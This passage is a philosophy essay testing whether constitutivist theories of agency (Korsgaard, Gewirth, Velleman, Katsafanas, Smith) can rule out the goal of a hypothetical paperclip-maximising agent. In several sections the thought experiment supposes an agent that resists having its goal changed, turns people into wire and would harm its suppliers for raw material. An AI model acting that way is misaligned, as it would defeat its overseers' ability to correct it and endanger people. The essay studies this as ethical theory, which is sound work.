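One explanation is that he doesn't think enough. Korsgaard describes a woman called Harriet, modelled on a character of Jane Austen's, who has all the rights and faculties of a free adult but settles every important question by asking Emma what to do. Harriet governs herself in a formal sense, but she takes her law from somebody else. Korsgaard thinks that a person who acts on self-love takes his law from his desires in much the same way. This account of being ruled is at least neutral, since it doesn't mention what the desires are for. But it doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, which reviews and corrects its own conduct. (*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that two of Korsgaard's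 arguments fail to show that even Harriet acts wrongly.)

Plato contrasts rulers who serve the whole city with rulers who serve themselves. A human tyrant also wants sleep, safety and company, and his obsession frustrates these wants, so we can say that it rules at their expense. The paperclip agent wants everything else only for the sake of paperclips, so it has no independent wants for its goal to override. Someone could still argue that the goal is bad for the agent, but they would need an account of the agent's good that didn't come from its aims.

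Defining a ruling desire as one that the agent never reconsiders doesn't distinguish the tyrant from the just person because, as Garnett observes, she is equally stubborn about justice. She will break a promise if she discovers that the survival of the world depends on it, whereas the tyrant presumably would break one only for his obsession. But the paperclip agent will also give up any plan, as long as it can keep its goal. If her commitment is integrity and the paperclip agent's is slavery, the difference must lie in what they are committed to.

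Korsgaard describes bad action in general as action that follows a principle other than reason's own. To decide whether the paperclip agent acts badly, we would need to know which principle is reason's own. If reason requires only a universal principle, the agent has one. If it requires the moral law, the agent's goal is excluded, but by the moral law rather than by the need for unity.

Pauer-Studer finds a similar tension in the theory as a whole. Korsgaard can derive morality from autonomy only if the categorical imperative is the law of every autonomous will, but she can explain wicked people only if such a will could adopt other laws. Pauer-Studer adds that wicked people often plan and reflect with great care, and may be highly unified. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard's theory fails on its own terms, based on what it implies about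 evil.

Korsgaard has a better argument. She says that nobody can choose to be an oligarchic person, because that would mean committing to stay unified only until temptation arises. A just person's commitment has to hold even if someone puts her on the rack. The paperclip agent might seem to fail this test, because it values its unity only as a means and would give it up for enough paperclips.

But the agent would make that decision wholeheartedly. A just woman might also take a drug that destroyed her mind if this were the only way to save her city, and it would be odd to call her disunified. Both are only conditionally committed to remaining agents, which is different from being half-hearted about what they are doing now.

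Several people have raised a related objection to Korsgaard, that a prudent egoist could be a unified agent. She replies that this depends on whether egoism has a coherent principle, which isn't obvious, because it is hard to say what counts as maximising one's own interests. Stating the paperclip agent's principle doesn't involve this difficulty.

### How much the form leaves open

Suppose Korsgaard could answer all this, and being a unified agent did require accepting the moral law. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) grants this and asks whether a unified agent could still be a consequentialist, someone who thinks we ought to bring about as much good as possible. Korsgaard, like most Kantians, thinks not.

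Korsgaard rejects the idea that the function of an action is to produce something. On her view, an action is an act done for a purpose, and we should judge whether doing that act for that purpose makes sense. Cummiskey agrees that this removes one easy route to consequentialism, but he argues that it doesn't show consequentialism is false. Korsgaard also says that the greatest overall satisfaction is a substantive end, so a principle of promoting it can't be formal. Cummiskey replies that this only prevents consequentialists from assuming that end at the start, and that correct deliberation might still lead to it. Kant himself thought that everyone must have the happiness of others as an end, and someone would have to show why we shouldn't promote it as effectively as we can.

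The universal law test doesn't help her, because if everyone tried to bring about the most good, there would probably be more good. The maxim about paperclips passed for much the same reason. Public reasons don't help much either, because if your reasons count for me as well as for you, I seem to have grounds for adding them all up. Cummiskey notes that Peter Railton defended consequentialism with a similar view of reasons.

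Korsgaard has a more ingenious argument about truth. If we are utilitarians, we should value the truth only when it is useful. But to find out whether it is useful, we have to tell ourselves the truth about its usefulness, so truth has to come before utility in our own thinking. She infers that utility can't be the principle that unifies a person, and therefore can't be the right principle between people. Cummiskey replies that how we should make decisions is a separate question from what makes actions right. We may need the truth to decide anything, even if truthfulness isn't what makes our decisions right. A Kantian also has to know the truth about whether her maxim is universalisable, but nobody concludes from this that the categorical imperative is subordinate to truth.

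Two sea captains are each in charge of an overloaded lifeboat. One would push a passenger overboard to save the other ten, and the second never would. Each has a principle that covers every case, applies it to himself, and is willing to defend it to the passengers. We can't use the demand for unity to decide which captain to imitate.

Cummiskey says only that it is an open question whether Korsgaard's theory excludes consequentialism. His argument suggests that much of morality would remain undecided even if Korsgaard had derived the moral law from lawfulness. It doesn't show that the moral law would permit turning people into wire, because his consequentialist, unlike the paperclip agent, gives weight to everybody's reasons.

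He also finds the account of unity incomplete, because neither the instrumental principle nor the categorical imperative explains how to combine a person's permissible ends into one life. A man who wants to be a monk and a jazz pianist could satisfy both principles and remain torn for years. Korsgaard calls the principle such a man lacks "the missing principle", and an agent with only one final goal does not need it.

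## Does valuing one's own autonomy commit one to valuing that of others?

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard gives another argument for morality, which starts from what people value rather than from what unifies them. She presents it as a new version of Kant's argument for the value of humanity. Freyenhagen's reconstruction of Kant's argument relied on the premise that a good will has absolute worth, which the paperclip agent could reject. Korsgaard reads Kant as starting from the fact that we must regard what we choose as good, which looks harder to reject. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth had already tried something similar in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starting from what an agent needs in order to act.

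The first step in both arguments is to show that an agent must take a certain attitude to its own agency. The second step uses consistency to extend that attitude to everyone else's agency. Critics have mostly attacked the second step, but the first is just as open to question.

### Reasons and identities

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She thinks they answer by consulting a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because she is a psychiatrist. If she revealed them, she might no longer be able to think of herself as the person she valued. Korsgaard thinks losing an important enough identity is as bad as death or worse.

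Most people have several identities and could lose any of them. A Quaker may leave the faith to fight for her country, and a Capulet who falls in love with a Montague may stop caring about being a Capulet. Someone could also think of herself only as the manager of her own interests. Korsgaard admits that her argument so far is formal and, in one sense, empty, because it doesn't settle which identity to have.

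She fills this gap with a regress. In one of two versions that Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, reconstructs, it goes like this:

1. To act, you must take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can do that only if the impulse fits one of your practical identities.
3. You can't adopt any particular identity unless you also adopt humanity as an identity. ("Humanity" here means being a reflective creature that needs reasons.)
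4. You can't adopt humanity as an identity unless you value it.
5. So you must value your humanity if you are to act at all.

The regress comes in at step 3. Suppose a man buys his daughter a toy because he is her father. If we ask why being a father matters, he can't answer that it leads him to buy toys, because that is a reason only for someone who already values being a father. If he adds that he is also a husband, we can ask why that matters too. Korsgaard thinks the questions stop only at his humanity, because he can't wonder who to be without being a creature that reflects.

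Stern doubts that they have to go that far. He imagines a loving son who knows that he might have turned out differently. Someone suggests that the son become a ruthless city trader and arrange profitable deals in the time he now spends visiting his sick mother. To take this suggestion seriously, the son would need a reason he could recognise, such as that his visits are making her worse. If nobody can give him one, he has no need to look for a deeper identity. Stern's objection seems right, because knowing that he could have been someone else doesn't by itself give the son a reason to doubt who he is.

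Stern thinks that another version of the argument does better. It relies on Korsgaard's rejection of realism, here meaning the view that some things are valuable or give us reasons whether or not anyone values them. If realism is false, being a father can't matter in itself. According to Stern, the only remaining explanation of why it matters is that it gives the man reasons and values to live by. But that matters to him only if he thinks it's important to lead a rationally structured life, and so only if he values himself as a rational agent.

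Korsgaard supports this way of thinking with the example of communitarians, who object that liberals picture people without any ties, when people need to belong to particular communities. She points out that a communitarian who argues this way is no longer speaking only as a member of her own village, because she is claiming that human beings need such ties and that it matters whether they get what they need. This is a good reply to the communitarian, who has brought up human needs herself. The loving son needn't appeal to human needs, because he can visit his mother simply for her sake.

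### Needing one's agency and valuing it

Both versions depend on a step from needing one's agency to valuing it as an end. Ordinarily, needing something doesn't imply valuing it as an end. People need oxygen for everything they do, but hardly anyone values it for its own sake. Korsgaard would answer that oxygen is only a physical condition of action, whereas our humanity is the source of the value of our ends. As she puts Kant's point, we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important.

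Stern defends this with the example of a piece of chocolate cake. The cake seems good because eating it would benefit me. It isn't good in itself, and my wanting it isn't enough to make it good, since I might want it because I am bulimic. But if I thought I and my life were utterly worthless, I could hardly see the benefit to me as a reason to eat it.

This argument is persuasive about cake, and it probably describes how some severely depressed people feel. It is less persuasive about things we do for other people. A man who thinks his own life is worthless may still pull a child out of a canal, and it would be strange to tell him that he had no reason to unless he mattered too. Stern reports the philosopher John Skorupski's general point that there might be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. Stern thinks Korsgaard would reply that it is no less mysterious how anything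 could be valuable by itself.

Even if value comes from us, it isn't obvious that we must value its source, just as someone with the power to award medals needn't deserve one. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) sets out Andrea Sangiovanni's objection, which distinguishes our reasons for affirming that something is good from our theory of what valuing consists in. A woman who gives money to a hospital may believe, as a philosopher, that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything, but her reason for giving is still that people are ill.

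Stern presents the argument as a modest one that shows only that agents must regard themselves as valuable. Korsgaard thinks this is enough, because value, like colour, is visible only from a certain point of view, and anyone who doubts that reasons are real should go and make a choice. That is a fair answer to people who want proof of value from outside human life, but it doesn't address the objections above, which concern what someone making a choice has to value.

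### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, described an idealised Mafioso. The Mafioso doesn't think that suffering is in itself a reason to relieve it, or that a promise is in itself a reason to keep it. He lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters as much to him as morality does to other people. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he feels that he would lose his identity if he failed. On Korsgaard's account, he seems to be obligated to do the hideous thing.

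Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, because obligations come from what people endorse on reflection. But she thinks reflection has its own rule, which is not to stop until we reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the Mafioso asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. If the rest of her argument works, that would commit him to the value of everyone's humanity, and his deeper obligation would be to leave the Mafia.

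Korsgaard rightly admits that the Mafioso's code has some hold on him. But her reply can't support the regress, since it assumes that the regress works. The Mafioso may have thought hard about his life and concluded that honour needs no further justification, just as the loving son concluded that love for his mother needs none. If the son can reasonably stop there, Korsgaard has to explain why the Mafioso can't, and the obvious explanation is that loving one's mother is good and murdering people is bad.

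O'Shea raises a similar worry in *A Law of One's Own*, arguing that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the resources people use to criticise their identities. If the Mafioso's endorsement is enough to bind him, his obligations are as valid as anyone else's. But if some standard determines which identities he should endorse, we need to know where that standard comes from.

Cohen also doubted that obligation has much to do with losing one's identity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen says that he could give nothing to distant people who are dying and still be himself. He might even think it was typical of him to be so selfish. This seems true to life, and it suggests that people have standards that don't come from their picture of themselves.

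In *Willing the Law*, Velleman (2004) offers Korsgaard a different way to treat the Mafioso. He suggests that someone can have no reason to do the right thing and yet be irrational for being the sort of person who lacks such a reason. His example is a husband who sees no reason to be nicer to his wife. We naturally imagine that the man has some reason to stay married, though he treats his wife as he would a stranger or an enemy. His cruelty may follow from the reasons he has, but he is irrational because he has committed himself to conflicting projects.

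Velleman thinks that Korsgaard's replies to her critics already contain a view of this kind. *Deep Reflection* (2016) objects that he conflates her theory of identity with his own theory of agency, and defends her more orthodox answer, that the Mafioso hasn't reflected enough. Velleman's suggestion is also seriously limited as a way of excluding goals, because it describes the husband's irrationality without mentioning what his projects are for. A Mafioso who loved his victims would be in a similar position, but one who had arranged his whole life around honour would not.

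### From my humanity to yours

Suppose that the regress works, and that every agent must value its own humanity. Korsgaard denies that consistency then requires the agent to value everyone else's. Consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, she says, but it can't make yours matter to me. She tries to close this gap by claiming that reasons are public, and in *The Sources of Normativity* she supports this claim with an argument borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

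Wittgenstein asked whether someone could have a word for a sensation if nobody else could understand the word. If I call something "S" whenever I feel like calling it "S", I can never be wrong, so the word has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons work in the same way. A reason requires someone to do something, and that person must be able to disobey. She concludes that a reason can't be essentially private, and that what binds me must be able to bind others too.

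Skorupski's objection, as Stern reports it, is close to Pauer-Studer's. Other people can understand an egoist's reasons, so those reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense. A shopkeeper's customers can even agree that he has a good reason to raise his prices without having any reason to help him make money.

Korsgaard's other example is more effective. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop because you objected. But you are just one person among others, so you have an obligation to stop when the stranger objects. Korsgaard says you could avoid this conclusion only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise.

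This is a good argument to use on people, because they resent being tormented. Resentment includes the thought that others owe us better treatment, as well as the desire for the torment to stop. Anyone who thinks this already accepts a principle about how people should treat each other. The argument makes her apply that principle to her own conduct, but it doesn't show that she had to accept it in order to act. A being that only wanted its own torment to end could fully understand what the stranger said and still continue the torment.

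What consistency requires also depends on what someone values about herself. In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), Kahn discusses Korsgaard's attempt to extend the regress to animals. Korsgaard says that we value avoiding suffering as sentient beings and not only as rational ones, so we must also value it in chickens and pigs. Kahn replies that we can consistently either value sentience wherever it occurs or value it in ourselves only as the sentience of a rational being.

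Korsgaard answers that nobody could sincerely make the second choice. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason for ever and can decide now whether someone will torture us afterwards. Surely, she thinks, we would care. Kahn describes a similar case to his students, in which someone wipes their memories before the torture, and says that only a handful think they should be afraid. This is weak evidence against her, since the students in his case would keep their reason, and they may be wrong about what they ought to fear. But even without this evidence, an agent that values its rational capacities only as its own, or only for what they produce, can be consistent without valuing anyone else's.

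### Gewirth's rights

Gewirth thought that he could do without the idea that agents must value themselves. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) set it out, runs roughly as follows, with each agent reasoning for itself:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary for acting successfully, whatever my purpose is, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
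4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, and others ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right.

"Well-being" here means the general abilities and conditions that action requires, so it includes being alive and reasonably healthy but not necessarily happy. Gewirth called the conclusion the *principle of generic consistency*. It requires agents to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own.

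Step 5 is the first step about how anyone else should behave. The Pomona College handout gives an indirect proof of it. Suppose that others have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then others may take them away, so I may end up without them. This contradicts my previous claim that I must have them.

But "must" expresses a need and "may" expresses a permission, so the two don't conflict. A chess player must keep her king safe if she wants to win, but she doesn't think her opponent does anything wrong by attacking it. Gewirth could reply that chess is optional, whereas everyone needs freedom and well-being. But a need doesn't become a right just by being unavoidable. Suppose two sailors in the water have one life jacket between them. Each must have it to survive, and each can fight for it without believing that the other has a duty to let go. If one sailor says that the other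 may take the jacket, he might mean only that no rule forbids it, not that he approves.

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld wrote the most thorough defence of the argument, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*. According to the publisher's description, he contends that people resist the argument because they misunderstand its method. Gewirth argues from within the agent's own point of view to show what the agent can't deny without contradicting itself, and doesn't claim to prove outright that agents have rights. As Beyleveld uses the term, a principle is "dialectically necessary" if agents who think they may violate it thereby contradict the claim that they are agents.

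This helps with step 5. The right is at first only prudential, meaning it rests on the agent's own purposes and not on a moral rule. When the sailor says that the other man ought to let go, he is saying what his own survival requires of the other man. He can hardly be neutral about that while trying to survive.

Gewirth's defenders also have an argument for step 6. Suppose an agent says that it has these rights only because it is highly intelligent. It must then accept that it would not have them if it were stupid. But if it were stupid, it would still be an agent and would still have to claim them. So the ground of the claim must be agency, not intelligence. A critique that shares its title with Gewirth's book, *Reason and Morality*, argues that he has not ruled out narrower grounds and that unequal rights therefore remain possible. But if every agent must claim these rights, the argument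 about intelligence seems sound.

However, the prudential reading that rescues step 5 is too weak for step 7. If "others ought to leave me alone" means only that my purposes require it, then I must grant only that every other agent's purposes require the same for that agent. The first sailor can accept this about the second and keep pulling at the jacket. If "ought" instead means that others have a reason to leave me alone, step 7 would give the second sailor a genuine right as well, but step 5 would then need more than the fact that the first sailor needs the jacket.

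Beyleveld would say that an agent has to regard its claim as justified by the fact that it is an agent, and not just as useful to make, so it must accept the same justification from others. This is the best reply available. The moral content enters with the idea of a justified claim, because an agent that thinks it has such a claim on everybody else already thinks that one agent's needs can give other agents reasons. Gewirth says, in a reply to three commentators, that every agent must hold that it has these rights "on pain of contradiction", but the sailor who only wants the jacket doesn't seem to have contradicted himself.

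### An agent that would scrap itself

The paperclip agent can take the early steps of Korsgaard's argument. It can step back from an impulse and ask whether acting on it would lead to more paperclips, and it can describe itself as a maker of paperclips. If we ask why it matters that it remains one, it will say that otherwise there would be fewer paperclips.

Korsgaard would then say that paperclips aren't valuable in themselves, so they can matter to the agent only because it wants them. But the agent doesn't treat its desire for them as what makes them worth producing. If it did, it would gladly let someone make it want grains of sand instead, since those are already plentiful. It would refuse because, as Bostrom argued, the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

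The agent can even agree with Korsgaard that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything. This is a theory about what value is, and accepting it doesn't give the agent any new aims. The agent can therefore reject the premise that an identity could matter only because it gives its owner reasons to live by. Its identity and its capacity to reflect matter to it as means to making paperclips, so it would give up both if that led to enough additional paperclips.

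A defender could insist that the agent must regard its goal as objectively good. Kahn includes this premise in his reconstruction of the regress, and says that on Korsgaard's view people who claim not to care whether their ends are good are confused or lying. That may be true of most people. But the agent seems able to choose between two factories, explain its choice and learn from its mistakes without any opinion on whether paperclips are objectively good. If acting requires such an opinion, Korsgaard is using a richer notion of action than the one nobody can escape, and she needs to show that the agent can't avoid acting in this richer sense.

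The agent can stop at step 4 of Gewirth's argument. It needs freedom and working parts to act, and it usually wants both. But it doesn't hold that it must have them, because its purpose is for paperclips to exist, whether or not it makes them. If a faster paperclip-making machine needed the agent's metal, the agent would let itself be dismantled.

Gewirth could point out that people can waive their rights, so an agent that agrees to be scrapped may still have had a right to refuse. But the agent might underestimate the faster machine and want to keep working. Its own goal would then be better served if someone dismantled it anyway. It could foresee such a mistake and leave instructions to ignore its protests. An agent that wants others to override it whenever that would produce more paperclips isn't claiming a right against interference.

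The agent claims that nobody should interfere with it when doing so would reduce the number of paperclips. It can apply this claim to everyone without contradiction. By the same reasoning, nobody should interfere with the wire supplier as long as he is more useful for making paperclips alive than dead. The argument about intelligence doesn't help here, because an agent that had become useless for making paperclips would have no reason to keep making the claim.

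Gewirth's argument is more likely to work on a slightly different agent, whose only final goal is that *it* should make as many paperclips as possible, and which therefore can't welcome a replacement. This agent may have to accept step 4, at least while it has paperclips left to make. But it is then like the sailor, who needs the life jacket but doesn't have to think the other man ought to let him have it.

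### Non-interference and help

If an argument of this kind worked, it would most likely establish a set of duties about rational agency. Michael Smith, who defends a different constitutivist theory, states two such duties. Agents must not interfere with anyone's exercise of their rational capacities, and they must do what they can to ensure that agents have such capacities to exercise. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets aside whether Smith's theory is true and asks what these duties would require.

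Respecting a person's choices can conflict with protecting her ability to make choices later. If a friend wants to take a drug that will damage her mind, stopping her interferes with her choice, but leaving her alone fails to protect that ability. Davis quotes Jessica Flanigan's observation that roller coasters, alcohol and falling in love can all be incapacitating, and nobody thinks this entitles others to step in. He also admits that studying econometrics would improve his knowledge of the world, and that he has a very strong desire not to spend a summer doing it.

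Davis argues that not interfering matters more than helping. The weaker version holds that when the two duties conflict, the presumption is against interference. The stronger version holds that non-interference is always required, while help is required only sometimes. This view would fit the common belief that harming people is worse than failing to help them. It would be impressive if anyone could derive that belief from the nature of agency.

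These duties would still leave out much of ordinary morality. Allan Gibbard objected that if valuing humanity means valuing reflective choice, we would have to oppose pain only when it affected people's ability to choose. Stern isn't sure that a Kantian would see this as much of a problem, but most people would think a painful illness is bad even for a patient who can still reason perfectly well. Gewirth's principle covers more because it also protects well-being. The table of contents of his *Reason and Morality* lists a duty to rescue among the principle's applications.

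The duties would forbid the paperclip agent to kill its supplier for raw material or cheat him out of his wire. But it could keep paperclips as its only final goal and treat the duties as limits on how to pursue it. Korsgaard's conclusion would also require the agent to value humanity for its own sake, so paperclips would no longer be its only final goal.

Goals that consist in violating someone's agency would conflict with duties to respect others' autonomy. Gibbard's coherent Caligula, for example, could no longer torture people who objected. But he might still want suffering for its own sake, and if the duties covered only rational beings, he could torture dogs.

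## Do self-understanding, power or the desires of an ideal agent exclude more?

Korsgaard and Gewirth begin with claims about action that are hard to deny, but they have trouble deriving conclusions about how to treat other people. Another way to avoid emptiness is to build more into agency at the start. David Velleman thinks everyone who acts is trying to make sense of what they do. Katsafanas thinks people who act are looking for resistance to overcome. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, argues that an ideal agent would want to help others and not interfere with them.

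Self-understanding, power and the desires of an ideal agent have more content than consistency or unity, so they are more likely to rule out the paperclip agent's goal, but they are also easier to doubt.

### Making sense to oneself

A woman who walks into her kitchen and realises she has no idea why she came will usually stop and wait until she remembers. On Velleman's theory, she stops because she wants to know what she is doing, and this desire always influences what she does. He holds that every action has a particular aim, such as getting a glass of water, and the further aim of being intelligible to the person who performs it.

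An action is intelligible in this sense when it fits what the agent knows about her own desires, habits and commitments. If a man thinks of himself as thrifty and knows he is short of money, it makes sense for him to walk past the jeweller's, and he would be puzzled to find himself going in. His reasons for walking past are the facts that would explain his doing so.

To argue that all agents have this aim, Velleman compares action with belief. If the sun is out, you are mistaken if you believe that it is raining, but not if you only imagine it. Aiming at truth is part of what makes a state of mind a belief, whatever the belief is about. Similarly, he thinks that aiming at intelligibility is part of what makes a movement an action. If someone drums her fingers without any idea that she is doing it, the drumming is just a movement of her hand, not an action.

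It isn't obvious that everyone who acts is trying to make sense. A shy man may grab the microphone at a wedding precisely because no one, including him, would expect it. Velleman can reply that this makes sense as the act of a shy man who is tired of being shy. But if every act can be described in a similar way, the aim of making sense doesn't rule out much.

Velleman claims only that the norms of agency indirectly favour morality. When two people deal with each other, neither can make much sense of their own part unless the other's part makes sense too. They are like actors improvising a scene in which each plays himself. Starting from nothing every time would be exhausting, so people settle on familiar scenarios, such as those for buying bread, turning down an invitation or apologising. These scenarios make up a shared way of life, which Velleman suggests will take on the shape of a morality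 because of what people need to improvise together. For example, it is hard to improvise with someone who lies about what he is doing.

This is plausible, but the pressure is towards whatever people already share. In a village where everybody knows how a blood feud works, a man who avenges his brother makes sense to himself and his neighbours, while a man who forgives the killer would have to explain himself. Perhaps communities tend over time to find scenarios that more people can join. That would depend on people needing each other and wanting similar things, and neither follows from the fact that they act.

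The paperclip agent may be the easiest agent of all to understand. It can explain why it bought a mine, sold a hotel and learned Portuguese by citing its single aim of making paperclips and some facts about the world. Most people want many things and are often unsure which desire moved them. A devoted doctor with three children and a drinking problem would find it much harder to explain her week in this way.

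On Velleman's standard, an action can make sense because we can explain it, even if we don't see the point of its goal. The agent knows that it wants paperclips, and buying a mine is what we would expect from an agent that wants them. Its plan therefore meets the standard even if we are baffled that anything would want so many paperclips. Velleman could tighten the standard so that only worthwhile goals made sense, but then he would need an account of which goals are worthwhile. It would also be much less plausible that everyone who acts aims at intelligibility in the tighter sense.

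A better objection is that the agent values understanding itself only as a means. This may not matter, because a constitutive aim needn't be a final goal. If Velleman insisted on an independent drive towards self-understanding, we could add one to the agent. It would then have two final goals, and it would still turn its neighbours into wire, even though it understood better why it was doing so.

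A shared way of life would not necessarily restrain the paperclip agent either. Among human beings, it would have a reason to play the part of a reliable customer as long as it needed suppliers. A community of paperclip agents would probably develop scenarios for sharing out the wire. These might include telling the truth and keeping promises, but they would not benefit anyone outside the community.

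The aim of intelligibility does rule out a few goals. For example, a man's only final goal might be never to know why he does anything. He could make good progress toward it by staying drunk, but that progress would make him do worse by Velleman's standard.

### Looking for resistance

Katsafanas thinks that earlier constitutivist theories failed to derive robust norms from a plausible conception of action. His own theory comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, and its main claim is that human action aims at power. An agent wills power in this sense if it seeks to meet and overcome resistance while pursuing some other end, so "power" here doesn't mean control over other people.

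Some activities clearly fit this description. A woman who does the crossword wants to fill in the grid, but she wouldn't thank anyone for handing her the answers, and if the puzzles get too easy she will look for harder ones. Katsafanas extends the idea to everything people do, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Drives motivate all human actions.
2. A drive differs from a desire for some result. It seeks its own expression, which means going on with a certain kind of activity.
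3. To go on with an activity, a person has to keep finding resistance and overcoming it.
4. So all human actions aim at meeting and overcoming resistance, whatever else they aim at.

(He has a separate account of reflective endorsement, on which action also aims at the agent's approving of what she does, in a way that learning more about her motives wouldn't undermine.)

If we add the principle that an aim sets a standard of success, people have some reason to seek difficulty in whatever they do. Katsafanas can then use this standard to assess other values. An ethic that presented an effortless life as the best one would require people to give up an aim that they can't give up.

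A review of Katsafanas's later book, *The Nietzschean Self*, understandably calls the main claim "rather incredible". A man with a headache doesn't look for the aspirin bottle that is hardest to open. His desire to be rid of the headache seems enough to explain what he does, so we need a good reason to believe he is also expressing a drive. Step 3 is doubtful too, because an activity can involve resistance without aiming at it. A swimmer has to push against the water, but she may be trying to reach the shore with as little pushing as possible. According to a review of the book in which Katsafanas first set out the theory, he sometimes dismisses worries about it too hastily after accepting similar worries about his rivals' theories.

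But suppose he is right about everyone who acts. The paperclip agent already meets plenty of resistance, which it is good at overcoming, because it has to make wire out of other materials. It doesn't want any more resistance. If an easy plan would produce a million paperclips and a difficult one would produce 999,000, it will choose the easy plan without regret. If the two plans would produce the same number, it won't care which it follows.

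By the standard of power, this is a shortcoming, but the agent could correct it while keeping its goal. It would have to care about difficulty as well as paperclips, perhaps by preferring to make them out of scrap from the bottom of the sea. The standard would therefore not exclude the agent's original goal, though it would add a second final goal if the agent has to seek resistance for its own sake.

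The change might even make things worse for other people. A pure maximiser leaves people alone if they are too much trouble, but an agent that likes resistance may prefer people who fight back. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could meet the standard by choosing victims who were hard to break. The standard counts most against the goals of lazy and peaceful people, such as wanting above all to meet as few obstacles as possible. Power therefore excludes some aims, but which ones it excludes has little to do with morality.

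Katsafanas's argument also has a limited range. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that he wants to justify normative claims that apply to all agents, regardless of their preferences, goals and characters, but his argument starts from a theory of human motivation. The paperclip agent wants a result and has no drive to keep doing something for the sake of doing it. For the argument to apply to this agent, Katsafanas would have to show that nothing could act without such drives, but the swimmer who wants to reach the shore suggests that something could.

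### What an ideal agent would want

Smith starts from a much more ordinary picture of action, in which someone acts when a final desire and a belief about how to realise it move her body in the right way. He then borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that the nature of some kinds of thing settles what counts as a good one. A good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught, but nothing about being a pebble makes one pebble better than another. Smith thinks agents are like burglars in this respect. A good agent is very good at knowing the world and realising her final desires in it, and an agent has reason to want whatever an ideal version of herself would want.

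Smith admits that nothing so far excludes even the worst goals. If a man wants to torture babies for fun, an ideal version of him, with perfect knowledge and perfect skill, may want exactly the same thing. Smith is making the emptiness objection himself here, against a view he attributes to Hume. He thinks constitutivists can answer it by showing that an ideal agent must have certain desires:

1. An ideal agent fully exercises both capacities, to know the world and to realise its desires. It does so *robustly*, which means across a wide range of possible circumstances, including ones in which it wants different things.
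2. The two capacities can conflict. For example, an agent might want to believe something now, whether or not it is true.
3. A more coherent psychology is closer to the ideal. The best way to remove the conflict is a dominant desire not to interfere with one's own present capacity to know. So an ideal agent has this desire.
4. Sabotaging one's knowledge tomorrow is no better than sabotaging it today. So an ideal agent also wants to keep its capacity to know and not to interfere with it later.
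5. The same is true of its capacity to realise its desires.
6. An agent directly controls only its present beliefs and desires. Its own later ones are like other people's in this respect, so it would be arbitrary to protect only its own.
7. So every ideal agent has dominant desires to help others have these capacities and not to interfere with them.

A desire is dominant if an ideal agent acts on its other desires only when doing so is compatible with this one. Smith derives quite a lot of morality from this. If a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays home because he doesn't feel like going, he has given her a false belief and wasted an evening she could have spent on something else she wanted to do. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that nobody outside the family can be trusted damages her ability to find things out and to act on what she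 wants.

An ideal version of the paperclip agent could still want paperclips for their own sake. But it would also want to help its wire supplier and not to interfere with him, and these desires would take priority. These priorities would rule out having paperclips as one's *only* final goal, and acting on any goal that required interfering with people. Smith's later work seems less strict. The abstract of *The Ethics of Agency* describes two moral principles, to help and not to interfere, and a non-moral principle, "Do what you want", which has to be weighed against them. How far the agent could go in pursuing paperclips would then depend on the weight of each principle.

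The agent should question the argument at step 3. Suppose someone offers it a million paperclips to alter its memory so that it believes the moon is hollow. The false belief won't affect its work, so it accepts. It has interfered with its own capacity to know, so it falls short of Smith's standard. But it wasn't confused or torn, because it had only one goal and valued a million paperclips more than accurate beliefs about the moon.

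Smith anticipates a similar reply from a follower of Hume, who could say that we should judge agents separately on knowledge and on getting what they want, and accept that they sometimes have to trade one for the other. Smith answers that we should accept such a divided ideal only if no more unified one is available. But we don't usually think about things with a function this way. A toaster that browns bread quickly is more likely to burn it, so a good toaster balances speed against the risk of burning. We don't infer that an ideal toaster must contain some further part that removes the conflict.

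### Missiles and neighbours

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski, 2016) concentrates on the later steps. According to Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski finds two assumptions that Smith hasn't defended.

One assumption is that an ideal agent must be able to stay ideal, as far as this is under its control. Steps 4 and 5 of Smith's argument depend on it. But many good things don't preserve themselves. A good missile, for example, destroys itself. Bukoski suspects that Smith describes agents differently because this suits his moral conclusions. The paperclip agent looks a lot like the missile, since it would melt itself down if that were the best use of its metal.

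Lindeman has an ingenious reply. Even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until it has done its job, and Lindeman thinks an agent's job never ends. Telling a joke is complete at the punch line, but spending time with friends is never complete, even when people stop and go home. Lindeman thinks that realising our deepest desires, such as caring for our families, is like spending time with friends, so an agent's capacities never finish contributing to it.

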